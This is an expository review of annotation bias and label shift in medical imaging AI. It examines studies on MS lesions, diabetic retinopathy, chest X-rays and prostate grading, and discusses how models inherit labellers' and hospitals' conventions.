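Outlines of brain lesions show individual habits in finer detail than a five-point grade does. In *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training*, Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019) used 21 MRI scans on which two people, one with four years' experience of this work and the other with ten, had outlined the lesions of multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages nerve tissue. The researchers trained identical neural networks on each person's outlines and compared the results using the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, and equals 1 when the outlines are identical.

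| Outlines used for training | Dice score against rater 1 | Dice score against rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (four years) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rater 2 (ten years) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The two raters' outlines had a Dice score of 0.73 against each other, so each network agreed with the other rater about as well as its own rater did. Training on a mix of both sets of outlines produced a compromise network that agreed with each rater nearly as well as a network trained on that rater alone.

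Rater 1 marked a smaller total volume of lesions than rater 2 on 15 of the 21 scans. On 20 of the 21, the network trained on rater 1's outlines marked a smaller volume than the network trained on rater 2's. As the theory predicts, training largely removes a rater's slips but keeps the habit of marking less, so the models can differ more consistently than the raters do. Doctors use total lesion volume to judge the severity of the disease, so patients would consistently look less ill if assessed with the first network than with the second.

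Networks also reproduced differences caused by the labelling tool. On 28 CT scans of bleeding in the brain, a radiologist outlined the blood once by hand and once by correcting a program's proposal. The hand-drawn volume was larger on 27 scans, and a network trained on hand-drawn outlines gave a larger volume than one trained on corrected outlines on all 28. Another network, trained to tell the two kinds of outline apart, was right 91.7% of the time on the radiologist's own outlines and 95% on those produced by the two trained networks.

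*Objective Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation* (Commowick, Istace and colleagues, 2018) describes the collection as repeated scans of only five patients, so the 21 comparisons behind the multiple sclerosis result are not independent.

### Dividing the loss between labels and scanners

Commowick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of scans from 53 patients, taken on four machines at three French hospitals. Seven annotators each outlined the lesions of every patient. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used this collection to estimate how much of a model's loss of performance at a new site comes from labelling and how much from the images. They treated each of the four machines as a separate centre.

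Their method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Zhang et al. (2022), in *Why Did the Model Fail?*, had already applied it to falls in model performance. The difficulty is that the effects of two changes may not simply add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's score falls by 6 points if only the labelling changes, by 3 if only the scanner changes, and by 12 if both change. If the labelling changes first, it accounts for 6 points. If it changes second, it accounts for 12 − 3 = 9. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

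labelling share = ½ × 6 + ½ × (12 − 3) = 7.5

scanner share = ½ × 3 + ½ × (12 − 6) = 4.5

The two shares add up to the full 12 points. With more than two possible causes, the method averages over every order in which they could change.

A hospital that has just received a model can observe only the combined fall in its score. Nobody has images from the old scanner labelled in the new way, so the researchers estimate the missing scores by reweighting the old data. They train a classifier to tell whether an image and its outline came from the old or the new setting. If the classifier gives an old case a 75% chance of being new, and the two settings have equal numbers of cases, that case gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The researchers use the model's weighted average score as the estimate of its score in the unobserved setting.

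This step could fail to separate the two causes. Gordaliza and colleagues' formula for the weights compares the image and outline together. To isolate labelling, it would also have to divide out any difference in the images alone. Otherwise, a new scanner could increase the share attributed to the annotators.

The first experiment trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's. The second trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth, a scanner in Bordeaux. The table gives the average drop in performance, in percentage points, with its spread. The detection score (F1) measures how well the model finds lesions, regardless of how accurately it traces their edges.

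| What changed | Measure | Due to labelling | Due to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Dice | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Annotator | Detection | 12.8 ± 14.8 | 5.8 ± 12.3 |
| Centre | Dice | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |
| Centre | Detection | 8.4 ± 9.8 | 14.2 ± 12.9 |

On average, the method attributed most of the loss to whatever the researchers had changed. But most of the spreads are larger than the averages, and the Dice loss between annotators ranged from almost nothing to 52.6 points, so the averages are of little use for predicting the result for a particular pair of annotators.

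The smaller shares roughly indicate the method's error. Changing only the annotator should produce no loss from the images, yet the estimated loss from the images was 5.8 points for detection, almost half the estimate for labelling. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have labelled different patients, but Commowick and colleagues report that all seven annotators labelled all 53 patients. Chance differences between the training and test patients, or errors in the weights, are more likely explanations. Gordaliza and colleagues say the next step is to test the method on simulated scans where the true shares are known.

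Commowick and colleagues offer simpler evidence that scanners affect performance. They tested 13 lesion-finding programs whose developers had seen no images from the Bordeaux scanner. The average Dice score was 0.38 on that scanner and between 0.48 and 0.50 on the other three. The same seven people outlined the scans from all four, so a change of annotators cannot explain the lower score, although differences between the patients might.

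The figures for labelling might be higher across separate hospitals, because the seven annotators had agreed on a common approach and each had to reach 80% agreement in training before starting. They still differed widely on one patient's scan, where five of the seven marked between one and eight lesions, with total volumes from 0.02 to 10.9 cubic centimetres. They disagreed so much about where the lesions were that the algorithm combining their outlines produced an empty consensus. A model scored against this consensus would be penalised for finding any lesion, although most of the experts thought there was at least one.

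### Does a model agree more with its own annotator?

Many developers can afford only one expert to label their training data. Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification for [18F] Fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT reports*, tested how this affected their model. The model reads the written reports of PET-CT scans, which doctors use to see how far lung cancer has spread, and answers four yes-or-no questions: is there a tumour, are lymph nodes affected, has the cancer spread further (metastasis), and is the report uncertain about any of these?

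One physician with 30 years' experience labelled all 2,498 reports from the hospital that supplied the training data. The same physician and a colleague with 14 years' experience then separately labelled 461 reports from another London hospital. If the model had learned the first physician's personal habits, it should agree more with that physician than with the colleague. The table gives Cohen's kappa:

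| Question | Model and its own annotator | Model and the second physician | The two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Lymph nodes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Metastasis | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Uncertainty | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The model agreed more with its own annotator on metastasis and uncertainty, but there was little difference for tumours or lymph nodes. Barlow and colleagues take the greater agreement as a sign of some bias towards that person's judgement, and suggest that questions about metastasis and uncertainty depend more on experience. An uncertain report has no definition comparable to the one the official staging rules give for a metastasis.

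The evidence for this bias is weak. The model can favour one physician only on reports where the two disagree. If everyone used each label about as often as it appears in the final agreed labels, the kappas imply about 33 such reports for metastasis, and the model agreed with its own annotator on about 22 of them. If the model were equally likely to agree with either physician, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. For the uncertainty label, the split was about 42 to 30, which could easily occur by chance.

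On uncertainty, the model also agreed more closely with each physician than the physicians did with each other, possibly because training averaged out some of the first physician's random errors.

A model trained on a consensus of several experts should agree about equally with each of them. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning for NSCLC PET/CT Segmentation*, three experts outlined lung tumours on scans from Vietnam, and a model was trained on their combined outlines. Its overlap with the individual experts was 81.5%, 82.2% and 81.8%, slightly higher than their average overlap with one another (80.2%). The model therefore did not copy one expert's style, but it could have learned a habit that all three shared.

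Developers can also train a separate model on each expert's labels and combine the models' outputs. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* compared this with combining models that were each trained on a mix of the experts' labels. Combining the single-expert models gave probabilities that better matched how often the predictions were right, and detected objects just as accurately. The test involved only two experts and a small dataset.

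### Majority vote or discussion

Experts can also settle disagreements by discussing them, which is called adjudication. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared adjudication with a majority vote on photographs of the retina. The photographs were graded for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to the most severe form. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

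After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as showing at least moderate disease. Individually, they had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote had identified 88.1%. Of the 25 photographs the vote missed, it had graded 22 as completely healthy. Most of the errors were grades that were too low, since discussion raised the grade of 97 photographs and lowered it for only 16. Yet agreement between the vote and the consensus was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. Weighted kappa penalises large differences in grade more than small ones, and most of the changes were a single step.

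Krause and colleagues also recorded why the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. In 69 cases the ophthalmologists had overlooked or misjudged microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are often the first sign of disease, and 63 of those grades were too low. In another 39 cases the disagreement was over whether a spot was real or an artefact such as dust on the lens, and 33 of those grades were too high. Each type of error recurred on a recognisable kind of image, so a model trained on the majority grades could have learned both.

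The discussion also showed that the specialists had followed different conventions. Yellow deposits near the centre of the retina can be a sign of swelling that needs treatment. Some specialists had counted deposits within two optic-disc diameters of the centre, but the study's limit for these photographs was one diameter. The researchers had used the wider limit for an earlier set of photographs, on which they adjusted the model. On the test photographs, the model raised 97 false alarms for swelling and missed 4 cases. The wider limit would lead to more false alarms and fewer missed cases, but so would the researchers' decision to make the model highly sensitive.

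Krause and colleagues say that a small set of adjudicated grades let them substantially improve their model. They trained it on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 adjudicated ones only to choose settings such as image resolution. The AUC for moderate or worse disease, measured against the adjudicated grades, rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986. But the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different design. The study did not compare it with a version tuned on majority grades, so it does not show how much the adjudicated grades contributed.

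The study shows that the reference standard can hide an improvement. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers scored the model against adjudicated grades. The gain was slight when they scored it against the majority vote, probably because sharper images helped the model find microaneurysms that the majority had missed, and these findings were counted as false alarms.

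Adjudicated grades still follow a convention. The specialists found the official definitions ambiguous in places and agreed among themselves on more precise ones. They later said that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. A model that follows their definitions may therefore disagree with competent doctors elsewhere.

Discussion helps only if people are willing to change their minds. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert saw three colleagues' labels for images from 115 heart-surgery patients who had received a nerve block, then set the final labels. The final label matched the majority in all 115 cases, including the 45 in which one colleague had disagreed. The majority may have been right every time, or the senior expert may have deferred to it.

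### Later work on retinal images

Adjudication is slow, so later studies of retinal screening used it selectively. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of Thailand's national programme, accepted any grade on which the software and the regional grader agreed, unless the photograph had gone to adjudication. If both gave a photograph the same wrong grade and it was not adjudicated, both would be counted as correct.

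Wang, Han and colleagues also concentrated on disagreements in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024), using 736,083 photographs from a Chinese screening programme. Their software had a sensitivity of 79.6% when judged by the original labels. Ophthalmologists then re-examined a sample of the photographs on which the software and the labels differed, and found that 560 of 880 apparent misses were errors in the labels. Applying these error rates to the whole collection raised the estimated sensitivity to 92.1%.

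Nobody re-examined the 91% of photographs on which the software and the labels agreed, including 632,457 that were negative according to both. If 1% of these negative photographs showed disease that needed referral, the software's sensitivity would fall back to about 80%. The correction is therefore reliable only if the software and the human graders rarely missed the same patients.

In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior specialists were asked to mark every visible lesion on 51 photographs. Of the lesions, 38% were marked by only one specialist, and just 10% of the microaneurysms were marked by all three. Interviews showed that some of the supposed microaneurysms were dust on the lens, which appeared at the same spot in different patients' photographs and had also misled experts in the study by Krause and colleagues nine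 years earlier. The specialists still largely agreed on the overall grade of disease, so a model trained to output grades may inherit much less disagreement than one trained to mark lesions.

The specialists' labelling styles were so distinct that it was almost possible to tell who had labelled an image. One specialist marked four times as many haemorrhages per image as either of the others, partly because that specialist used the contrast-enhancement tool more often. Many lesions were marked as exactly 10 pixels wide, the default brush size in the software. On average, the area that two specialists both marked was 16% of the area that at least one of them marked.

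A simple model trained on a larger dataset that included these photographs reached 43% by the same measure, and Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues remark that models seem to reproduce experts' annotations more closely than other experts do. The comparison is unfair because the annotators of that dataset had corrected a program's suggestions, while the three specialists had started with unmarked photographs. When one of the specialists and two junior colleagues later each corrected the same set of suggestions on 16 of the photographs, their annotations overlapped by 71%. More than 90% of the lesions came directly from the suggestions, so most of this agreement reflects the program rather than the annotators' independent judgement.

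## Comparisons of datasets from different hospitals

Datasets from two hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and radiologists' reporting habits, and often in the software that turns reports into labels, whereas only the annotators differ when several experts label the same scans. Researchers who compare chest X-ray datasets across hospitals mostly agree that models score worse on data from hospitals they weren't trained on, but disagree about whether differences in the images or in the labels explain the drop.

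### The case for blaming the labels

The claim that labels are the main problem goes back to Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*. They used X-rays from five hospital systems, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and two sets of new labels that other groups had made for NIH images.

| Collection | Images | Source of the labels | Positive for pneumonia |
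|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 31,000 | A program reading reports | 0.5% |
| San Juan Hospital, Alicante | 62,000 | Physicians (27%) and a program reading Spanish reports | 3.3% |
| Stanford Hospital | 64,000 | Irvin and colleagues' program | 16.0% |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 45,000 | The Stanford and NIH programs, separately | 6.1% and 5.6% |
| Indiana University network | 3,267 | A program | 2.1% |
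| NIH images relabelled for a Kaggle contest | 30,227 | One radiologist per image | 31.6% |
| NIH images relabelled by Google | 1,695 | Three readers per image | Not labelled |

The shares for Stanford and Boston leave out images without a definite yes or no label. Cohen and colleagues matched 18 findings across the collections and trained models on each of the four large collections. They tested every model on every collection that had labels for the same finding.

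Enlarged heart, edema and pleural effusion transferred best. Atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity transferred reasonably well. "Infiltration" transferred worst, and Cohen and colleagues describe its results as "inverted" between the NIH and Alicante. "Infiltration" is a loose term for a hazy patch in the lung, and Rafferty and Rajan excluded it from their comparison as ambiguous. For pneumonia, the NIH model did badly elsewhere, and the other models did badly on the NIH labels but well on other collections.

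Cohen and colleagues argue that if only the images had changed, it would be surprising for more than half the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much. Their argument is weak evidence, because a change in the images can also affect some findings more than others. The researchers had shrunk every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, which preserves the outline of the heart but can erase a thin fracture line. On Google's labels, models from other hospitals detected pneumothorax well and fractures very poorly. The images came from the same hospital in both cases, so a general difference in scanners is not enough to explain the gap, but lost detail could explain it.

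### Ruling out a difference in cut-offs

Two models can appear to disagree only because one gives higher scores. To remove this effect, Cohen and colleagues found the cut-off that best separated positive from negative cases in the test set for each model (the one with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate), then rescaled the model's scores so that this cut-off became 0.5. If the best cut-off was 0.8, a score of 0.79 became 0.49 and counted as negative, while a score of 0.9 became 0.75.

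If two models rank the test patients in the same order but one gives scores twice as high, their best cut-offs will fall at the same place in the ranking. Once each model uses its own best cut-off, both will flag the same patients and their kappa will be 1. Models that still disagree after this adjustment must rank patients differently.

The adjustment also removes the simplest kind of annotation shift. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different severity cut-offs, both models rank patients by severity, so they agree perfectly after the adjustment. The disagreements that Cohen and colleagues measured must therefore have another source. The hospitals may apply a label to different kinds of cases, or the models may respond differently to unfamiliar images.

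Models trained on the same collection from different random starting points agreed at a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86, which Cohen and colleagues treat as the upper limit on agreement. Models trained on different collections agreed poorly on uncommon findings. Some pairs disagreed although both models had high AUCs, and others agreed although both had low ones.

Two good models can easily disagree about a rare finding. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, and each of two models flags all 20 along with 100 healthy patients. Each model has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 90%. If their false alarms are unrelated, they will share only about 10 of them, and kappa will be 0.15. A low kappa may therefore mean only that the models raise false alarms on different healthy patients, and it doesn't prove that two hospitals define a fracture differently.

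### The same images with different labels

The relabelled NIH images are better evidence because only the labels change. Cohen and colleagues compared the labels using the F1 score, which is high only if most positives in each set are also positive in the other. For pneumonia, the original and Kaggle labels had an F1 of 10%.

Much of this gap comes from different definitions of pneumonia. The Kaggle radiologists marked any lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues counted each one as pneumonia, which gave 9,555 positive images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, counted only 1,353 pneumonia labels in the full NIH collection of 112,120 images. Even if all 1,353 were among the 9,555, the F1 score between the two sets of labels would be only 25%.

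The Kaggle and Google labels are easier to compare, because both came from people looking at the images for lung opacity. The F1 score between the two sets of labels was 73%. Google's three readers disagreed among themselves about opacity on 10% of images and about nodules or masses on 6%.

These comparisons show that the same X-ray can get different labels and that the difference can be large, but they do not measure how much of a model's drop in performance at another hospital comes from the labels.

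### The case for blaming the images

Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) ran a similar comparison in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* and attributed the losses mainly to differences in the data, such as different equipment and patients. The table gives their average AUC over eight findings.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Boston | Tested on Alicante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
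| NIH | 0.834 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| Stanford | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| Boston | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| Alicante | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.830 |

For every hospital, the model trained there did best on average. The Stanford and Boston models scored only 0.04 below the local model on each other's data, while the NIH model scored 0.12 below it at Stanford and 0.09 below it in Boston. Stanford and Boston used the same program to extract labels from reports, and Pooch and colleagues name the extraction method as a possible cause. But the two collections also had similar distributions of pixel brightness, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

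Zech and colleagues showed that a model can easily tell hospitals apart. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue, but most parts of the image helped to identify the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

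When a finding is more common at one hospital, a model can score well on combined data by recognising which hospital an image came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a positive pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, using no other information, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test data, because most of the positive labels came from Mount Sinai and most of the negative ones from the NIH. A neural network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined data, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. It scored 0.815 on patients from Indiana, which was not in its training data.

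To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues put together five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the labels were positive in every set, but the hospitals' shares varied:

| Positive at Mount Sinai | Positive at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
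| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the model performed on data from the hospitals it was trained on. The drops in performance at Indiana are less certain than these gains, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error are about ±0.09.

Training and using a model within one hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network told images from inpatient wards and the emergency department apart without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia labels were more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

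The effects of images and labels are also hard to separate in these results. Zech and colleagues attribute the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai partly to sicker patients and partly to their own labelling program, which counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. A model that can recognise the hospital can learn a separate labelling convention for each one, as in the earlier example of enlarged hearts on bedside films. It then fails at a third hospital because the images are new and because nothing in its training determines which convention applies there.

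### Seven architectures and four collections

Rafferty and Rajan repeated the cross-testing with seven network designs, using the NIH, Stanford, Boston and Alicante collections. They compared only six labels, and used only X-rays taken from back to front so that the patient's position could not explain the differences.

Rafferty and Rajan found much larger losses in performance than Pooch and colleagues had. Their models trained on Boston data had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89 in Boston but only 0.50 to 0.58 at Stanford, which is close to chance. The labels are unlikely to be the reason, because the same program labelled both collections and the Boston model of Pooch and colleagues had reached an AUC of 0.763 at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan used 35,892 Boston images, compared with nearly 250,000 in the earlier study, so their models may have relied more on details specific to Boston's images.

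Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance depends more on the pair of hospitals than on the network design, but some of their results do not fit this well. When they tested the Boston models at Alicante, one design had an AUC of 0.860 and a closely related one had 0.485. Stanford models ranged from 0.543 to 0.880 there. All seven designs were tested against the same Alicante labels, so if those labels had been incompatible with Boston's, none should have reached 0.860. More likely, some networks learned features that also worked on Alicante's images and others did not. Each design had only one training run, so much of the variation may be due to chance.

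Unlike Cohen and colleagues, Rafferty and Rajan kept the cut-offs they had chosen at the training hospital. In most tests elsewhere, the models caught more than 90% of positive cases but raised false alarms for most healthy patients. Tests with fixed cut-offs better reflect what a hospital would experience if it installed a model without adjusting it, but their results combine the effects of a poor cut-off and a poor ranking, and only the cut-off can be corrected with a modest number of local labels.

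Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which collection an image came from. It was right for at least 99.9% of the images from Boston, the NIH and Alicante and 89.7% of those from Stanford. Many of the images contain text, such as the letter marking the patient's left or right side, so this accuracy does not prove that the lungs look different. It also does not show that a model trained to find pneumonia uses these clues.

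### Labelling programs have conventions of their own

Two programs labelled the same reports in the Boston collection, so comparing their labels isolates the effect of the labelling program. Cohen and colleagues report that the programs rarely contradicted each other. Even for fracture, the most disputed finding, their definite labels disagreed in only 0.6% of cases. From this and similar results, the researchers conclude that better programs may not solve the problem and that the differences more likely come from radiologists' training and judgement.

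The figure of 0.6% is small partly because fractures are rare. On the images that Cohen and colleagues used, the Stanford program marked 972 fractures, 40% more than the 696 marked by the NIH program. Among the images on which the programs disagreed, the researchers found only one that the NIH program alone had marked as a fracture. At least one program therefore makes a systematic error of a kind that a model can learn.

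Two programs can also agree on a wrong label. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from Boston and 120 from Stanford, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows the share of labels each radiologist accepted.

| Label | Boston, radiologist 1 | Boston, radiologist 2 | Stanford, radiologist 1 | Stanford, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
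| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Overall, the radiologists accepted between 49% and 59% of the labels. The sample contained equal numbers of common and rare labels, so these figures don't show how many labels are wrong in the full collections. The figures for lung cancer also reflect a decision by Rafferty and Rajan, who had renamed the collections' "lung lesion" label "lung cancer" on a radiologist's advice. A radiologist who saw a harmless lesion could therefore reject the label. The two radiologists disagreed about whether to accept the label on about 20% of the images, usually because one saw the finding and the other saw nothing or could not make it out.

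Rafferty and Rajan then read the original reports for images on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. At Stanford, the report agreed with the radiologist in 64 of 70 cases and with the label in 5. In Boston, it agreed with the radiologist in 61 cases and with the label in 8. In most of these cases, the hospital's radiologist had written a reasonable report and the program had misread it. Better programs could correct many of these errors, contrary to what Cohen and colleagues suggest.

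The audit could not correct all the labelling errors because it mostly checked findings labelled as present, so it could reveal false positives but few omissions. Among the 500 Stanford studies that Jain and colleagues examined, 101 had an enlarged heart that was visible on the image but missing from the report labels. No program can extract a finding that the report does not mention. The opposite error was common for effusion, with 65 cases positive in the report but negative on the image. Radiologists who could see a patient's earlier X-rays often reported a "trace residual" effusion that was too faint for someone with only the new image to call positive.

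These omissions can also make a model seem to transfer better than it does. Enlarged heart was one of the findings that transferred best between hospitals, but in Jain and colleagues' comparison, its report labels agreed poorly with its image labels (kappa 0.29 to 0.34). If radiologists at two hospitals leave out the same kinds of enlarged hearts, a model trained at one will score well at the other but miss the same kinds of patients at both.

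Jain and colleagues tried to recover the missing findings by training a language model to predict, from the wording of a report, what a radiologist would see on the image. They trained it on the outputs of another model applied to the X-rays. The language model's average F1 against the image labels was 0.14 higher than that of Irvin and colleagues' program, and it also matched the image labels better than the radiologist who had read the reports did. But hospitals differ in which findings their reports leave out. A model that has learned from Stanford reports to infer an enlarged heart when none is mentioned could add false labels at a hospital where radiologists always mention one.

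### Gleason grading across laboratories

The same question applies to prostate biopsies, which are labelled without a report-reading program. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and gives it a Gleason score based on how abnormal the glands look. Doctors convert the score into a grade group from 1 to 5, and the difference between groups 1 and 2 can determine whether a patient gets treatment.

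*Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer* compared the grades of 35,258 Dutch patients from 40 laboratories. Grading at more than half the laboratories differed significantly from the national average. With about 880 patients per laboratory, a difference of three or four percentage points can be statistically significant, and the researchers did not adjust these comparisons for differences between patients. But they found considerable variation even between pathologists in the same laboratory, who probably see more similar patients. A model trained on one laboratory's grades could therefore learn a local standard.

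Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024), in *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, tested how well grading models transfer between countries, using 10,616 biopsy slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. A model trained and tested on slides from both centres had a weighted kappa of 0.888 against the recorded grades. Kappa fell to 0.247 when they trained the model only on Radboud slides and tested it on Karolinska slides. The drop was large for all twelve image-analysis networks that they tried as a starting point.

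Gustafsson and Rantalainen attribute the loss to the slides' appearance, which differs because the centres use different laboratory procedures and scanners. Giving both centres the same mix of grades reduced the loss only slightly, so differences in how common each grade is cannot explain most of it. They did not test whether the two centres' pathologists grade the same slide differently. Adding some Karolinska slides to the training data quickly restored most of the performance, but those slides had both Karolinska's colours and its pathologists' grades, so the improvement does not identify the cause.

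The size of the loss suggests that the images were the larger problem. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) reports that agreement between pathologists usually ranges from about 0.5 to 0.8, well above 0.247. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) also found that the scanner affected agreement. A model trained on Radboud labels agreed with two human raters at 0.73 to 0.81 on images from a Grundium scanner, but at only 0.66 and 0.63 on images from a Hamamatsu scanner.

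Smaller differences are harder to attribute. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, the model's agreement with recorded grades ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 across regions when healthy tissue was included, and from 0.52 to 0.81 for cancerous samples alone. The wider range could reflect regional grading habits, but some regions had few cancers, and pathologists usually disagree with each other by about as much. Including healthy tissue hides much of this variation because pathologists and models rarely confuse it with cancer.

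### Six clinical trials with similar scanners

Differences in labels would be easier to separate from differences in images if the hospitals used the same mix of scanners. Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Generalization*, came close to this with brain scans from six clinical trials in multiple sclerosis. Each trial had used about 80 scanners at many centres, so scanners did not differ consistently between trials, and the researchers reprocessed all the images in the same way. The same company had produced the lesion outlines for every trial, with trained annotators correcting the output of a program. The main known difference was that the company had changed the program over time.

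For each trial, the researchers trained a model on 60% of its 390 patients. A model trained on one trial of relapsing-remitting disease, in which symptoms come and go, had a Dice score (a measure of overlap between outlines) of 0.78 on its own trial. It did equally well on another relapsing-remitting trial and on a trial of secondary-progressive disease, a later stage. It scored only 0.65 to 0.68 on the other three trials, one of which also studied secondary-progressive disease. The scores varied with the version of the labelling process rather than the type of disease, which is good evidence that differences in the outlines caused the drop.

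Combining all six trials did not help an ordinary model. Although it had six times as much training data, it did worse than the single-trial models on five of the six trials, because it could not tell which style of outline to produce. Nichyporuk and colleagues therefore gave the network the name of the trial as an extra input. At each layer, the network standardises its internal values z by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ, then applies

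γₛ (z − μ) / σ + βₛ

Here, s is the trial, and the network learns the numbers γₛ and βₛ only from that trial's patients. All the trials share the rest of the network. Choosing another trial's γ and β makes the network outline the same scan in that trial's style. With the right trial selected, the model scored slightly higher than the single-trial model on all six trials.

In another experiment, Nichyporuk and colleagues deleted every lesion of ten voxels (three-dimensional pixels) or fewer from half of one trial's labels, to imitate a hospital that ignores small lesions. A model trained on both labelling styles learned each one. When the researchers switched it to the style without small lesions, its F1 for detecting small lesions fell from 0.784 to 0.496, but its Dice score fell only from 0.854 to 0.850. Small lesions have so little volume that a hospital comparing models only by Dice score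 could overlook the difference.

The method can also adapt to a new trial with few examples. Nichyporuk and colleagues trained a model on two trials, then adjusted only γ and β using ten labelled scans from a third. The Dice score on the third trial rose to 0.834, from 0.806 with the more suitable of the two existing styles. The researchers also used labelled scans from 100 patients in the new trial for validation, so a hospital with only ten labelled scans might not do as well.

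### Should a hospital adapt a model to its own labels?

Pooch and colleagues recommend training a model on a large public collection and then fine-tuning it (training it further) on a small dataset from the machines it will be used with. This is sensible if the difference between the datasets comes from the machines and the hospital's labels are correct.

Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning a model on a hospital's own data. They warn that the model would probably just learn that hospital's biases, which can differ from what the images really show. This warning assumes that there is a fact about each image that a local label can get wrong. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their other claim that the "ground truth" is subjective, because a local label can be biased only if there is a right answer.

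Nichyporuk and colleagues accept that several sets of labels can be equally valid. One hospital may outline lesions to count them and another to measure their volume, and these purposes need different labelling styles. On this view, the hospital is right about the labels it needs, and a model that matches them is working correctly.

Whether a model should learn a hospital's way of labelling depends on why labels differ between hospitals. The edge of a multiple sclerosis lesion fades into healthy tissue, so any exact boundary is partly a choice. Adopting one hospital's choice does little harm as long as nobody compares lesion volumes between hospitals that chose differently. "No pneumonia" misread as "pneumonia" is an error, and a model should not learn it. Gleason grades fall between these two cases. Pathologists can reasonably disagree about a borderline biopsy, but if a model copies each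 laboratory's standard, two patients with the same tissue may get different treatment.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score at a new hospital without making it better at reading images. Suppose the hospital's reports leave out most enlarged hearts on bedside films. Fine-tuning on those reports would teach the model to stop flagging enlarged hearts on such films, and its score on the hospital's own labels would rise.

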